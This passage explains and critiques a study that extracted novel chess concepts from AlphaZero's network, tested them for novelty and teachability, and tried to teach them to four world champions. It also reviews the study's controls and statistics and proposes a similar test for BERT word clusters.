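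The next filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through the network. They then compared the rank of the two sets of activations, which is the number of independent directions each set spans. The rank was higher for AlphaZero's games, at 8,269 versus 7,857 in layer 19 and 6,771 versus 6,544 in layer 23. The board positions themselves had almost the same rank (728 and 730), so the researchers doubt that more varied positions explain the difference. They searched for new concepts in these two layers.

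For each vector, they then measured how well the main directions of each set could rebuild it:

novelty = (error using k human directions) - (error using k AlphaZero directions)

For example, suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), the main direction of the human games is (1, 0), and that of AlphaZero's games is (0, 1). With k = 1, the human direction leaves a squared error of 0.64 and AlphaZero's leaves 0.36, so the novelty is the difference, 0.28. The researchers kept a concept only if its novelty was positive for every k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching test. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teaching test, and 17 or 18 of those would also pass the novelty test.

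The score measures novelty relative to the games grandmasters have played, and grandmasters may know an idea that they seldom get to use. The vectors also came from positions in AlphaZero's own games, so they may fit the directions of those games better even if they contain no idea that is new to people.

### Lessons for four world champions

Finally, Schut and colleagues tried to teach the remaining concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player solved about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and then solved new puzzles from the same concepts. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between those solved before and after the study phase. They never named the concepts or told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to.

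A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

| Player | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The published table gives the fourth player a gain of 6%, which doesn't follow from the counts.)

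In one puzzle, the grandmaster made the natural move of developing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn on h6 had not left the black king vulnerable, but instead leaves White better. In a second puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepared to sacrifice a pawn close to its own king, against the usual advice about king safety. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

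Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, often by improving piece placement. They admit that it isn't immediately clear what the examples have in common or why they form a single concept for AlphaZero. They also compared the vector with vectors for known concepts and found a link to "space", the amount of the board a side controls. They suggest that a really new concept may need a new term.

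The players' improvement is hard to interpret because all four had the same lessons. No comparison group solved both sets of puzzles without studying AlphaZero's solutions, and none studied random AlphaZero positions between the two sets. The student networks had the second control, but the players didn't, so the results don't show whether the players learned a particular concept or what AlphaZero's moves are generally like. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may have primed the players to look for complicated and counterintuitive moves. They think world champions are less susceptible to this than weaker players because they look for such moves anyway.

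The study also covered only 13 concepts. Players improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The study reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But if the error is calculated across the 13 concepts, it must be at least about 0.3 given those counts. The gain is then less than three times its standard error, which still suggests a real improvement, but much less strongly than the published figures do.

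Hewitt and colleagues cite the chess study as a case in which people learned a machine's concepts. But Schut and colleagues, who ran the study, call the human part of it preliminary and a proof of concept.

Their design could be useful outside chess, because it tests whether people have learned a category without requiring anyone to describe it. Researchers could show people some of the words in one of BERT's unnamed clusters, each in its sentence, and ask them to pick out other members from a mixture. If people succeeded, the cluster would have a pattern they can learn, even if they couldn't explain it. A second group could study words grouped by an untrained network, to show how much of the success came from patterns that don't depend on training. A failure would be less conclusive, because the category might just be too unfamiliar to learn from a few examples.
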